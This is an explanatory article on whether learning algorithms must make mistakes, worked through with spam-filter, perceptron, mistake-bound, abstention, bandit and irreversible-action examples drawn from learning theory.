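# Error in learning algorithms and whether advanced AI could perform without mistakes

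## What counts as a mistake in a learning system

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers write a procedure that finds a program's rules from examples or by trial, rather than writing the rules themselves. The procedure starts with poor rules, compares their results with the results its designers want, adjusts the rules slightly, and repeats, often millions of times and often choosing what to try next partly at random. This raises the questions of whether a system that learns this way must make mistakes, whether those mistakes are a working part of learning or a defect that better engineering would remove, and what the answers imply for the claim that a sufficiently advanced AI would make no errors. All three answers depend on which kind of mistake is meant, because the word covers several different things.

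### A spam filter from first guess to daily use

*Spambase* (Hopkins et al., 1999), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, describes each of 4,601 emails with 57 numbers and labels it as spam or not spam. Forty-eight of the numbers give the percentage of the email's words that match a particular word, such as "remove" or "order", six do the same for single characters, and three measure runs of capital letters.

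A simple spam filter multiplies each number describing an email by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the email is spam. The weights are the filter's parameters, the numbers that learning changes. If they all start at zero, every email gets a probability of 0.5, so the filter's first guesses are no better than chance.

Learning consists of correcting the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a half-trained filter gives an email labelled spam a 0.3 probability of being spam. The training program turns the gap between guess and label into a single number, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the true label, here 1.20. In gradient descent, the program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and how steeply, and moves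 each weight a small step that way. For this type of filter, the step is the product of a chosen step size (say 0.1), the gap between label and guess (0.7) and the value of the feature. If "remove" makes up 1% of the email's words and "order" 2%, giving feature values of 1 and 2, their weights rise by 0.07 and 0.14, while the weights of absent words do not change. Leaving the remaining features aside, the same email would now get a loss of 0.97 and a probability of 0.38, which is still below one half.

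Bottou and Bousquet describe two basic versions of gradient descent in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Plain gradient descent averages the correction over all the training examples before each step. Stochastic gradient descent bases each step on a single example picked at random.

Deployment begins when the filter starts sorting email that nobody has labelled. To turn an output such as 0.75 into a decision, the engineer has to choose a threshold above which email goes to the spam folder, as Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains. In the simplest arrangement, the engineer also freezes the weights at this point.

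A spam filter may receive email in deployment that does not resemble the email it was trained on. The good email in Spambase came from work files and personal correspondence, so the name "george" and the area code "650" are strong signs that an email is not spam. These clues are useful in a personal filter for the people who supplied the email but work poorly for strangers. Paul Christiano, in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), treats the division into a training period and a later period of guaranteed good performance as little more than a convenient idealization, because even thorough training data will miss some features of the domain. If a developer trains a system for a month and then releases a frozen copy, he argues, nothing guarantees its behaviour without strong assumptions about the data, and the copy may repeat one error indefinitely. Email providers therefore keep collecting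 corrections. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

### Mistake, loss, regret and suboptimality

A mistake is a single output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task. For the spam filter, it is a classification that differs from the email's true label. The Spambase documentation says that filters typically misclassify about 7% of emails, and that blocking good email is much worse than letting spam through. Moving the filter's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the engineer sets it so that no good email in the dataset is blocked, 20–25% of the spam gets through.

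Modern filters do far better, according to their makers. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, an undated product page, claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails every minute. At those rates, up to about 10,000 unwanted emails a minute could still get through. The figures also leave out good email that ends up in the spam folder.

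Loss measures how far an output is from the desired one, and it can be above zero even when the output counts as correct. With a threshold of one half, a spam email that gets a probability of 0.75 goes to the right folder, but its loss is still 0.29. Gradient descent will therefore keep adjusting a filter even after it sorts every training email correctly. A nonzero loss does not mean that the system makes mistakes, and arguments about flawless AI go wrong when they equate the two.

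The remaining two terms depend on the idea of a policy, the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. The filter's weights and threshold together make up its policy. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, in which the learner has no labels. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its actions can also change which situations come next. A filter would learn this way if its only signal were user complaints. It would then get no signal about some of its mistakes, since a user who never opens the spam folder never complains about a good email inside it.

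The number of errors a learner has made can therefore depend on who is counting. Christiano counts an output as an error from the learner's perspective only if it leads to a suboptimal payoff. If people review a random 1% of decisions, one such error means an average of 99 uncorrected bad decisions followed by one that someone corrects. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes a reinforcement learner's objective as collecting as much reward as possible while behaving. This does not always require the best action in every possible situation, because the learner may never encounter some of them.

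Regret is the total reward a learner gives up, over a period, compared with a stated reference policy. Where the measure is loss and not reward, regret is the extra loss. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, uses spam filtering as one of his examples and takes as the reference the best fixed decision in hindsight:

regret = (total loss of the filters in use, email by email) − (total loss of the best single filter for the whole period)

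Suppose an email filter learns as messages arrive and makes 90 mistakes on the first 1,000, while the best fixed filter, which nobody could have identified beforehand, would have made 70. If each mistake counts as one unit of loss, the learning filter's regret is the difference, 20. With zero regret, it would still have made 70 mistakes. Hazan's test of a good algorithm is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which here is the number of emails. If regret grows with the square root of that number, for instance, a regret of 10 after 100 emails becomes 100 after 10,000, and the regret per email falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

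A suboptimal choice is worse than the best available one, but it can still be correct. Suppose that, for a user, losing a good email is ten times as bad as reading a spam email, and an email is spam with probability 0.75. Delivering it has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, while blocking it has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Blocking the email is therefore suboptimal, even though blocking such emails is correct three times out of four and delivering them is a mistake just as often.

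### Good decisions that end badly

That result does not depend on machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The encyclopedia sets the chance of rain at 60%, which makes carrying the umbrella the better choice. If the chance were 10% and the utilities stayed the same, leaving it behind would be better.

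| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility, 60% rain | Expected utility, 10% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | Dry, encumbered (5) | Dry, encumbered (5) | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | Wet (0) | Dry, free (10) | 4 | 9 |

When the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella at home is clearly the better choice, even though the walker will get soaked on one such day in ten. Getting wet on that day doesn't mean the walker reasoned badly. A walker who took the umbrella every day would stay dry but lose almost half the expected utility.

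*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates the same distinction with a man who crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. The chapter defines rationality as maximising expected performance and perfection as maximising actual performance. No designer can build a perfect agent without a way to foresee outcomes. Crossing a busy road without looking is still irrational by the chapter's standard, even if no truck comes, because looking first was an available and better action.

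The claim that a system "makes no mistakes" therefore has at least four readings:

- It is never wrong in outcome. Every spam email goes to the spam folder, no good email does, and the walker is never caught in the rain.
- It never does worse than the best choice given the evidence. It may still leave the umbrella at home and get wet.
- It is never wrong after training. Whatever it got wrong while learning does not count.
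- It is never wrong in a way that people can foresee. It may err, but nobody can say beforehand where or in which direction.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A reckless driver who has never had an accident meets the outcome standard but fails the evidence standard, and the soaked walker does the reverse. No system can reliably meet the outcome standard when the available evidence leaves the result uncertain, and more intelligence helps only if it brings more evidence. It is more reasonable to require that a system choose as well as the evidence allows, but this is still demanding because the system needs sound probabilities and enough computation to compare its options. Christiano's objection, that a system may at any time encounter something its training data left out, applies to the after-training standard. The foresight standard is relative to an observer, so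 a system could meet it for a casual user and fail it for a specialist. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the reference site Arbital, calls an agent that meets this standard "efficient" relative to that observer. Somebody who predicts flawless AI may have any of the four standards in mind, and a proof that AI cannot meet one does not rule out its meeting the others.

### Where a trained model's error comes from

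A mistake rate of 7% does not reveal what an engineer would have to change to lower it. The standard analysis splits the rate into parts by comparing four predictors. Let R₀ be the error rate of the best possible predictor that uses the same inputs. R₁ is the rate of the best filter in the family under consideration, for example all filters that add up weighted word frequencies. R₂ is the rate, on new email, of the filter in that family that fits the training examples best. R₃ is the rate of the filter that the training run delivers. Then

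R₃ = R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂)

Bottou and Bousquet name the three differences approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error, and average them over the random draw of training examples. Their sum excludes R₀, the error rate of the best possible predictor, because it measures only the excess over that rate. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls R₀ the Bayes error. It is also known as irreducible error, and it remains because the inputs do not determine the answer. For example, if one person's unwanted advertisement and another's welcome newsletter have identical word counts, a filter that uses only word counts cannot classify both correctly.

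The figures below are invented, except that they add up to the 7% typical of Spambase.

| Part of the error | Source | Invented size | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible (R₀) | The inputs leave the answer open | 2.0% | More informative inputs, such as the sender's history |
| Approximation (R₁ − R₀) | No filter in the family matches the best predictor | 1.5% | A richer family of filters |
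| Estimation (R₂ − R₁) | The training emails are a limited sample | 2.5% | More training emails |
| Optimisation (R₃ − R₂) | Training stopped before reaching the best fit | 1.0% | More computation |

Irreducible error is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. Let the filter see who sent the email, and R₀ itself may fall.

When computing time is limited, reducing one of the other three parts can increase another. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out that an engineer who wants a more exact fit may then have to use fewer training examples or a simpler family of models. In the invented case, cutting optimisation error from 1.0% to 0.2% might mean training on half the emails. If estimation error then rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, the total would rise to 7.2%. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that when computing time is the limit, a deliberately inexact fit can give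 a better model, because the time saved is used to train on more examples.

Textbooks usually describe a further trade-off. A small family of models cannot express the right rule (underfitting), while a large one contains complicated rules that fit accidents of the sample (overfitting). *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets it out in these terms. The division of error into parts holds by simple arithmetic, but the trade-off does not follow from it, as *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out directly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that classical theory would suggest that learning should be impossible for some networks in practical use. The theory does not prove this, and a very large network can have lower approximation error without generalising badly.

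Bottou and Bousquet also assume that the training examples come from the same distribution on which they measure the error. A filter that relies on "george" can have a low total error in their calculation but do badly in the mailbox of someone who knows nobody named George, and none of the four parts of the total will include those mistakes.

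## How many mistakes a learner must make before it knows the rule

Online learning theory drops the separate training period and the assumption that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The learner receives one example, predicts its label, sees the correct answer, revises its rule if necessary and goes on to the next example. Its error count includes every mistake from the first example onward.

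Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, measured a learner in this setting by the largest number of mistakes it could ever make. His limits on that number hold for any examples in any order, even if they are picked by an adversary, an imagined opponent who knows how the learner works and tries to make it fail. The limits therefore also hold for an ordinary stream of email, provided that one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right.

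### Halving the list of candidates

Suppose one word marks an email as spam, and the learner has a list of 1,024 words that it might be. This gives 1,024 candidate rules of the form "an email is spam if and only if it contains this word". The halving algorithm keeps the rules that agree with every label so far. For each new email, it predicts what most of those rules predict, and once it has the correct label, it deletes the rules that were wrong.

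Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the remaining rules disappear. One mistake leaves at most 512 rules, two leave at most 256, and ten leave only one. The algorithm never deletes the true rule, so the last survivor must be the true one and an eleventh mistake is impossible. In general, if there are N rules and the algorithm makes M mistakes, at most N/2ᴹ rules survive, and at least one always does:

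1 ≤ N/2ᴹ, and therefore M ≤ log₂ N

This guaranteed maximum is called a mistake bound, and it holds however long the learner runs. It grows slowly with the number of rules and is only 20 for a list of about a million. For some lists, the learner can make far fewer mistakes than the bound. If exactly one of 1,024 possible messages is spam, the bound is 10, but a learner that predicts "not spam" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the spam message.

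The halving algorithm's weakness is the computation needed to check every rule on the list. If any combination of the 1,024 words might mark spam, the number of rules has 309 digits. Littlestone's practical alternative, Winnow, keeps one weight per word. When it misses a spam email, it doubles the weights of the words present, and when it blocks a good email, it sets them to zero. If any of three words marks an email as spam and the other 1,021 are irrelevant, Winnow makes at most 62 mistakes. The halving algorithm would make at most 27, but it would have to check 178 million three-word rules.

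### The perceptron bound

The perceptron, an algorithm from 1958, chooses among infinitely many rules, so counting them gives no bound on its mistakes. Like the spam filter described earlier, it computes a weighted sum of an email's features and predicts spam if the sum is positive. It changes its weights only after a mistake, adding the email's feature values if it missed spam and subtracting them if it blocked good email.

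Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes if a straight line (or, with more than two features, a flat surface) through the origin separates the two classes. When the perceptron classifies emails, each email is a point whose coordinates are its feature values. R is the distance from the origin to the farthest email, and γ, the margin, is the distance from the separating line to the nearest email.

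For example, a spam email that contains "remove" three times and "george" once is at (3, 1), and a good email with the counts reversed is at (1, 3). The line where the two counts are equal separates them. Both points are √10 from the origin and √2 from the line, so the bound, which is the square of the ratio of these distances, is 10/2 = 5 mistakes.

1. The weights start at (0, 0), so the spam email scores 0. The usual analysis counts this tie as a mistake, and the weights become (3, 1).
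2. The good email now scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so the perceptron wrongly blocks it. Subtracting (1, 3) gives weights of (2, −2).
3. The spam email now scores 4 and the good email −4, and both predictions are correct.

The perceptron made two mistakes, within the limit of five. The limit would still be five if a million more emails arrived, as long as each was on the correct side of the line, at least √2 from it and no more than √10 from the origin.

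*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the correct separator, so after M mistakes the weight vector's length is at least Mγ. The perceptron is corrected only when its current weights give the email a score of zero or the wrong sign, so each correction adds at most R² to the squared length, and after M mistakes the length is at most R√M. Since Mγ cannot exceed R√M, M cannot exceed (R/γ)².

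The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the number of features does not appear in the bound. Irrelevant features can still raise the bound, because every extra word in an email moves the email farther from the origin and so increases R. Littlestone cites experiments in which a perceptron's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, whereas Winnow's bound grows only with the logarithm of that number.

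A perceptron can rarely separate real emails perfectly. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that the limit on mistakes then becomes (R/γ + √L)², where L is the sum, over the perceptron's mistakes, of how far each email falls short of the margin on its correct side, measured in units of γ. In the example above, two mislabelled copies of the spam email would give L = 4 and raise the limit from 5 to 17, and it would keep rising if more bad labels kept arriving.

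### Mistakes that no learner can rule out

No algorithm, however clever, can guarantee that it will avoid mistakes with the 1,024 one-word rules. An adversary can choose each email and label it after seeing the learner's prediction. The first email contains 512 of the words. If the learner predicts spam, the adversary declares the email good, which leaves the 512 rules whose words were absent. If the learner predicts good, the adversary declares it spam, which leaves the other 512. Each later email contains half of the remaining words. The learner gets ten emails in a row wrong, and one rule still agrees with all ten labels, so it could have been the true rule from the start.

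The Littlestone dimension extends this argument to any family of rules. Its definition uses a tree in which each email has two branches, one for each label, and each branch leads to another email. The tree is complete to depth k if every path of k labels from the top agrees with at least one candidate rule. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth for which such a tree exists. It measures how many times in a row an opponent can present a case for which both answers are still consistent with the evidence so far.

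With a tree of depth k, the opponent can force k mistakes on any deterministic learner, meaning one whose past observations fully determine its next prediction. The opponent can work out every prediction in advance, follow the branches that make each one wrong, and choose the rule at the end of that path before the first email arrives. If the learner guessed partly at random, the opponent could not work out every prediction in advance.

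Littlestone also found an algorithm that never exceeds this number. Like halving, it splits the remaining rules by the label they give the next email, but it predicts the label whose rules can support the deeper tree, not the label with more rules. The two sides cannot both have trees of the full depth k, because joining them under that email would make a tree of depth k + 1. Each mistake therefore reduces the remaining depth by at least one. In one of his examples, with nine rules and eight possible inputs, halving can make three mistakes, while this algorithm makes at most two.

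For a finite family that contains the true rule, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes is therefore exactly the Littlestone dimension. A deterministic learner that must always answer may be lucky and make fewer mistakes, but more intelligence or computing power cannot improve its guarantee. A shorter list of candidate rules can improve it, but the learner must already know something about the problem to shorten the list.

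### Who chooses the examples

Consider rules that call an email spam if its share of capital letters reaches some unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose first that emails arrive at random from one fixed source, and that the learner sets its cut-off at the lowest share it has seen in a spam email. It never blocks good email, and it misses a spam email only if that email has a lower share of capitals than all earlier spam. Among the first 1,000 emails, at most one spam email can have a lower share than all the other spam, and it is equally likely to be in any position. The chance of a mistake on the thousandth email is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of mistakes over the first million emails is at most about 14.

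An adversary can force the same learner, or any other deterministic one, to make mistakes forever. It first presents an email with a share of 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. It then does the same with a share of 0.25 or 0.75, whichever is in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be, and continues this way. Each label leaves half of that range, so some cut-off always agrees with all the labels so far.

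Littlestone gives a finite version of this example. An adversary can force n mistakes when there are 2ⁿ possible cut-offs, so 10 mistakes for 1,024 cut-offs and 20 for about a million. Yet the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of these rules, which governs learning from random examples, is only 1. This dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules cannot do this even for two emails, because no cut-off makes the one with fewer capitals spam and the other one good.

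The number of mistakes therefore depends on the source of the examples as well as the learner. A real mailbox doesn't exactly match either extreme, but a spammer who tests messages against a filter until one gets through behaves more like the adversary than a random source.

A mistake bound also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. Littlestone notes that an adversary could repeat one easy email a million times before sending something new. Christiano shows how much damage a single late mistake can do when feedback is rare. In his example, an AI system says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. A checker asks the same question about each half of the range, compares the answers, picks one half and repeats until a single number remains, which a person checks by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answer for the full range is wrong,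 but the check has a 7,999 in 8,000 chance of missing the cause. He concludes that designers should build systems that can withstand a few failures at the worst moments, because they cannot predict when failures will happen.

### Learning without wrong answers

All of these lower bounds assume that the learner must answer every time. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets it say "I don't know" instead, but counts a single wrong answer as failing the whole run. The aim is to limit how often the learner abstains. In the simplest method, it keeps every rule that agrees with the labels so far and answers only when all of them give the same prediction. Otherwise it abstains and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least one rule. With 1,024 rules, it makes no mistakes and abstains at most 1,023 times.

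Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is there without a particular peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either of them is. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The owner therefore needs to abstain at most 89 times, and many of the later predictions will be about groups that have never met.

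The framework came out of reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions determine what data it gets. In another example from the same paper, an agent has to find the lowest-cost route out of three. If it fits plausible costs to its first trip, it estimates 13 for the middle route and 14 for the other two, and then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. An agent that separates known from unknown costs tries the top route, because it recognizes that it can't yet work out that route's cost from its data.

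In each of the three families below, an adversary can force a learner that never gives a wrong answer to abstain 1,023 times, even where a learner that guesses would make only one mistake.

| Family of 1,024 rules | Mistakes an adversary can force if the learner must answer | Abstentions it can force if the learner may never be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One word marks spam | 10 | 1,023 |
| A cut-off on a scale | 10 | 1,023 |
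| Exactly one possible message is spam | 1 | 1,023 |

A learner that is allowed even one mistake can abstain far less often. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives a method based on how many of the remaining rules disagree with the majority. With 1,024 rules, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 disagree, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention removes at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 32 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and the learner then abstains whenever those disagree. The total is at most 64 abstentions, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces this to about 45. With four mistakes allowed, 20 abstentions are enough.

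Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does and on whether someone, such as a mentor, can supply the answer after each abstention.

Noise also weakens the guarantee. No finite number of tosses can show with certainty how often a biased coin lands heads, so Li and colleagues allow a small probability of failure. Under their formula, the learner abstains on about 1,060 tosses before giving an estimate within five percentage points at 99% confidence.

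### When the true rule is not on the list

The no-mistake guarantee assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose that the candidates are the 1,024 one-word rules, but an email is actually spam if it contains either "remove" or "order". The learner first sees a spam email that contains "remove" and no other word on the list. It abstains, gets the label and deletes every rule except the one for "remove". When an email arrives that contains only "order", the remaining rule predicts "not spam". The learner abstains only when its rules disagree, and it has just one left, so it gives the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

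In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the learner sees the correct label only when it abstains, so it would never discover this error and would repeat it with every similar email. Saying "I don't know" protects the learner when it is uncertain which candidate is right, but not when all the candidates are wrong. When a language model says "I don't know", even the first protection is not guaranteed.

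Li and colleagues left open the problem of learning without assuming that one of the candidates is correct. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) addressed it three years later. KWIK stands for "knows what it knows", and "agnostic" means without that assumption. The halving algorithm also depends on the assumption, since it may delete every rule on its list if none is correct. For such cases, theorists usually bound the learner's regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule on the list, instead of its total mistakes.

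### Generating text with few invalid outputs

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves that a logarithmic limit also holds for a learner that generates text rather than classifying it as a spam filter does. In the paper's model, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, and the true language is one of a known list. In each round, the generator produces a string that has not yet appeared as an example, and an adversary then reveals a new valid string. Nobody tells the generator whether its own string was valid. With 1,024 languages on the list, it can still keep its invalid outputs to ten or fewer. For a list of any length, there are languages for which no generator can guarantee fewer invalid outputs than the base-2 logarithm of that length, rounded down.

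The method starts by giving every language a weight of 1. At each step, it produces the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. After seeing the adversary's string, it sets the weight of every language that lacks that string to zero and doubles the weight of every language that contains it but not the generator's string. The total weight never rises, because the languages containing the generator's string had at least as much total weight as those containing the adversary's. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true language, which cannexceed the starting total of 1,024, so the method makes at most ten mistakes.

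The model covers only part of what people want from a chatbot. A chatbot has to answer the question it receives, while the generator may pick any valid string, meaning any string in the set, that has not yet appeared as an example. The examples must also be valid, although a modified method tolerates some errors and produces at most 30 invalid strings when there are 1,024 languages and five invalid examples.

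When the list of languages is infinite, the bound on the number of mistakes depends on the true language's position in the list. For the language in position 1,024, the method makes at most 30 mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that making few mistakes can conflict with making the last mistake early. For some infinite lists, any generator that matches the best earlier guarantees on when it makes its last mistake will, in the worst case, make at least 1,023 mistakes on the language in that same position.

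A guarantee that mistakes will eventually stop may therefore mean little in practice. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, study how the number of mistakes grows over a fixed number of rounds. If the family of languages has a finite Littlestone dimension, a generator can make the share of invalid outputs shrink towards zero at a rate that holds for every language in the family. A finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does not guarantee this. They also consider the family of all languages that leave out only finitely many strings, where a generator can eventually stop making mistakes whichever language it faces. But for any generator and any number of rounds, the family contains a language that excludes every string the generator produces in those rounds, so all of its outputs are invalid.

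## What trial and error costs, and mistakes that cannot be undone

A spam filter that receives the correct label for every email learns the same thing whatever it predicts, so it never has a reason to choose an answer it thinks is wrong. But many learners see only the result of the action they chose. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, for example, does not find out how that patient would have done on another. Such learners sometimes have to try an action that looks worse to find out whether it is.

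### Two slot machines

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different payout rates, plays one per round and sees only that machine's result. Suppose there are two machines, A, which pays out 50% of the time, and B, which pays out 60%. The gambler doesn't know either rate and will play a million rounds. Each play of A yields 0.1 fewer payouts on average than a play of B.

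The greedy policy is to try each machine once and then always play the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A pays out on its first play and B does not. B's average is then zero, while A's stays above zero because A has paid out once, so the gambler plays A for the rest of the million rounds and gets about 100,000 fewer payouts than B would have given. Even if the gambler went straight to B in every other case, the policy's expected regret would be about 20,000 payouts.

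A simple remedy is to pick a machine at random in 10% of rounds. The gambler then keeps collecting evidence about both machines and soon discovers that B is better. But the random picks continue after the discovery, so the losses continue at the same rate for as long as the gambler plays. Over a million rounds, 100,000 picks are random, and about half of them land on A. Those 50,000 plays of the worse machine add up to a regret of about 5,000 payouts.

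### The least that exploration can cost

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how far a better policy could reduce these losses. Their lower bound applies to every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, whatever the machines' payout rates are. This condition rules out "always play B", which makes no mistakes here but would fail completely if A were the better machine. If the worse machine pays out at rate a and the better one at rate b, then over a large number of rounds T the expected number of plays of the worse machine is at least about

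ln T / K, where K = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly the gambler can tell, from playing the worse machine, that its rate is a and not b. For rates of 50% and 60%, K is 0.0204, so the gambler must play A about 49 times for each unit of ln T. When T is one million, ln T is 13.8, so the gambler must play A roughly 680 times, for a regret of 68 payouts.

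The logarithm comes from the amount of evidence the gambler needs before giving up on A. A might really pay out slightly more than 60% of the time and have had a run of bad luck. Each payout from A makes a 60% rate 1.2 times as likely, relative to a 50% rate, and each failure makes it 1.25 times less likely. Because A actually pays out half the time, the evidence against the higher rate grows by about 2% per play. If the higher rate were true, abandoning A would cost the gambler something in almost every remaining round, so the chance of abandoning it wrongly has to fall to about one in a million. At 2% per play, that takes about 680 plays.

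This figure is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only as the number of rounds grows, so a real policy may make more or fewer such plays in any given million rounds. The difference in growth rate matters more. Going from one million rounds to ten million would add only about 113 plays of A to the minimum, while the gambler who picks at random 10% of the time would make 450,000 more.

The bound also depends on how similar the machines are. If B paid out 90% of the time, the minimum would be about 27 plays of A. If B paid out 55% of the time, the minimum would be about 2,750, because the gambler would need more evidence to tell the machines apart. Each play of A would cost only half as much as before, though.

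Some well-known policies achieve logarithmic growth. An upper-confidence-bound policy rates each machine at the highest payout rate still plausible given its record, then plays the machine with the highest rating. Thompson sampling randomly draws a payout rate for each machine from the gambler's current beliefs, then plays the machine with the highest draw. Both policies play A less often as evidence accumulates.

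### Why exploring is not an error of judgement

All 680 plays of A are suboptimal from the viewpoint of someone who knows the payout rates, but the gambler does not know them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with a short calculation. In every round, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and an uncertain one, whose reward is 0 until it switches to 1 in some unknown round, if it ever does. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the reward never switches, a 25% chance that it is 1 from the start, and a 25% chance that it switches in a later round. Each round counts for 10% less than the one before, so the current round carries a tenth of the total weight.

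Trying the uncertain action at once will probably fail. A failure costs half a unit of reward in a single round, which comes to 0.05 after weighting. A success raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 in every round from then on, a gain of 0.5. The expected gain is therefore

0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0875

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, updating them as evidence comes in. In this case, such an agent has to explore early, even though it expects any single early attempt to fail. A failed attempt is not an error of judgement, because trying was the best choice given what the agent believed at the time.

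The agent uses the same arithmetic to decide when to stop trying the uncertain action. Suppose it tries that action in round 100 and gets nothing. It now estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever produce a reward, and another attempt has an expected loss of about 0.045, so it keeps to the safe action from then on. If the uncertain action would have started to produce rewards in round 5,000, the agent will never find out, and it will get half the reward it could have had for the rest of its life.

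A Bayes-optimal agent can thus make fewer exploratory mistakes than the Lai–Robbins bound requires, because it is not guaranteed to find the better option in every case. How well it decides when to stop also depends on its initial beliefs. An agent that was initially more optimistic about the uncertain action would have kept trying it longer.

### When varied cases do the exploring

A learner can sometimes collect evidence without acting against its own estimates. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a bandit problem in which each round involves a different individual, such as a patient who needs one of two drugs. The benefit of each drug is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics plus random noise, and the doctor has to learn the weights. A greedy doctor always prescribes the drug with the higher estimated benefit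 for the current patient.

If the doctor's current estimates favour one drug for some patients and the other drug for the rest, the doctor keeps prescribing both, and learns about both without ever giving anybody the drug that looks worse. Bastani and colleagues call the condition that ensures this "covariate diversity". It requires that, whatever the estimates are, each drug looks better for some share of the patients, and that the patients in that share still differ from one another in every characteristic and combination of characteristics. With two drugs and some standard technical assumptions, the greedy doctor's regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, and no policy can make it grow more slowly.

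The condition fails if one drug can look worse for every patient. If it does, the doctor stops prescribing it and never discovers that the estimate was too low, just as the greedy gambler never returns to machine B. Without covariate diversity, or with three or more drugs, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee only that the greedy policy succeeds with some probability. When it fails, regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. Their Greedy-First algorithm begins greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they are not.

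Other work supports the view that learners often explore more than they need to. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under similar diversity conditions, the greedy policy almost matches the best regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem, averaged over the learner's prior beliefs. Bastani and colleagues also cite an experiment on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than many alternatives on more than 400 of the datasets.

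The greedy doctor still prescribes the worse drug to some patients while the estimates are poor, and the total of these mistakes still grows with the logarithm of the number of patients. Diversity only means that the doctor never has to prescribe a drug that looks worse at the time. This can matter a great deal in medicine, where knowingly doing so may be unethical. Bastani and colleagues point out that in marketing, an experiment with an unsuitable advertisement may lose a customer permanently.

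### Heaven or Hell

In the slot-machine model, a bad play loses at most one payout and the same machines are available in the next round, so a permanently lost customer does not fit the model. Theories about learners whose actions have lasting effects usually still assume that losses are temporary, either because somebody regularly returns the learner to its starting point or because it can always get from any situation to any other. The learner can then try everything without permanent harm.

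Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. They point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which, so it cannot guarantee that it will choose the better one.

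If the two actions were swapped in a second world, the agent would have the same information in both worlds and so would behave the same way. In at least one of them, it must therefore choose Hell with probability at least one half. With rewards of 1 and 0 per round, its expected regret in that world over a million rounds is at least about 500,000.

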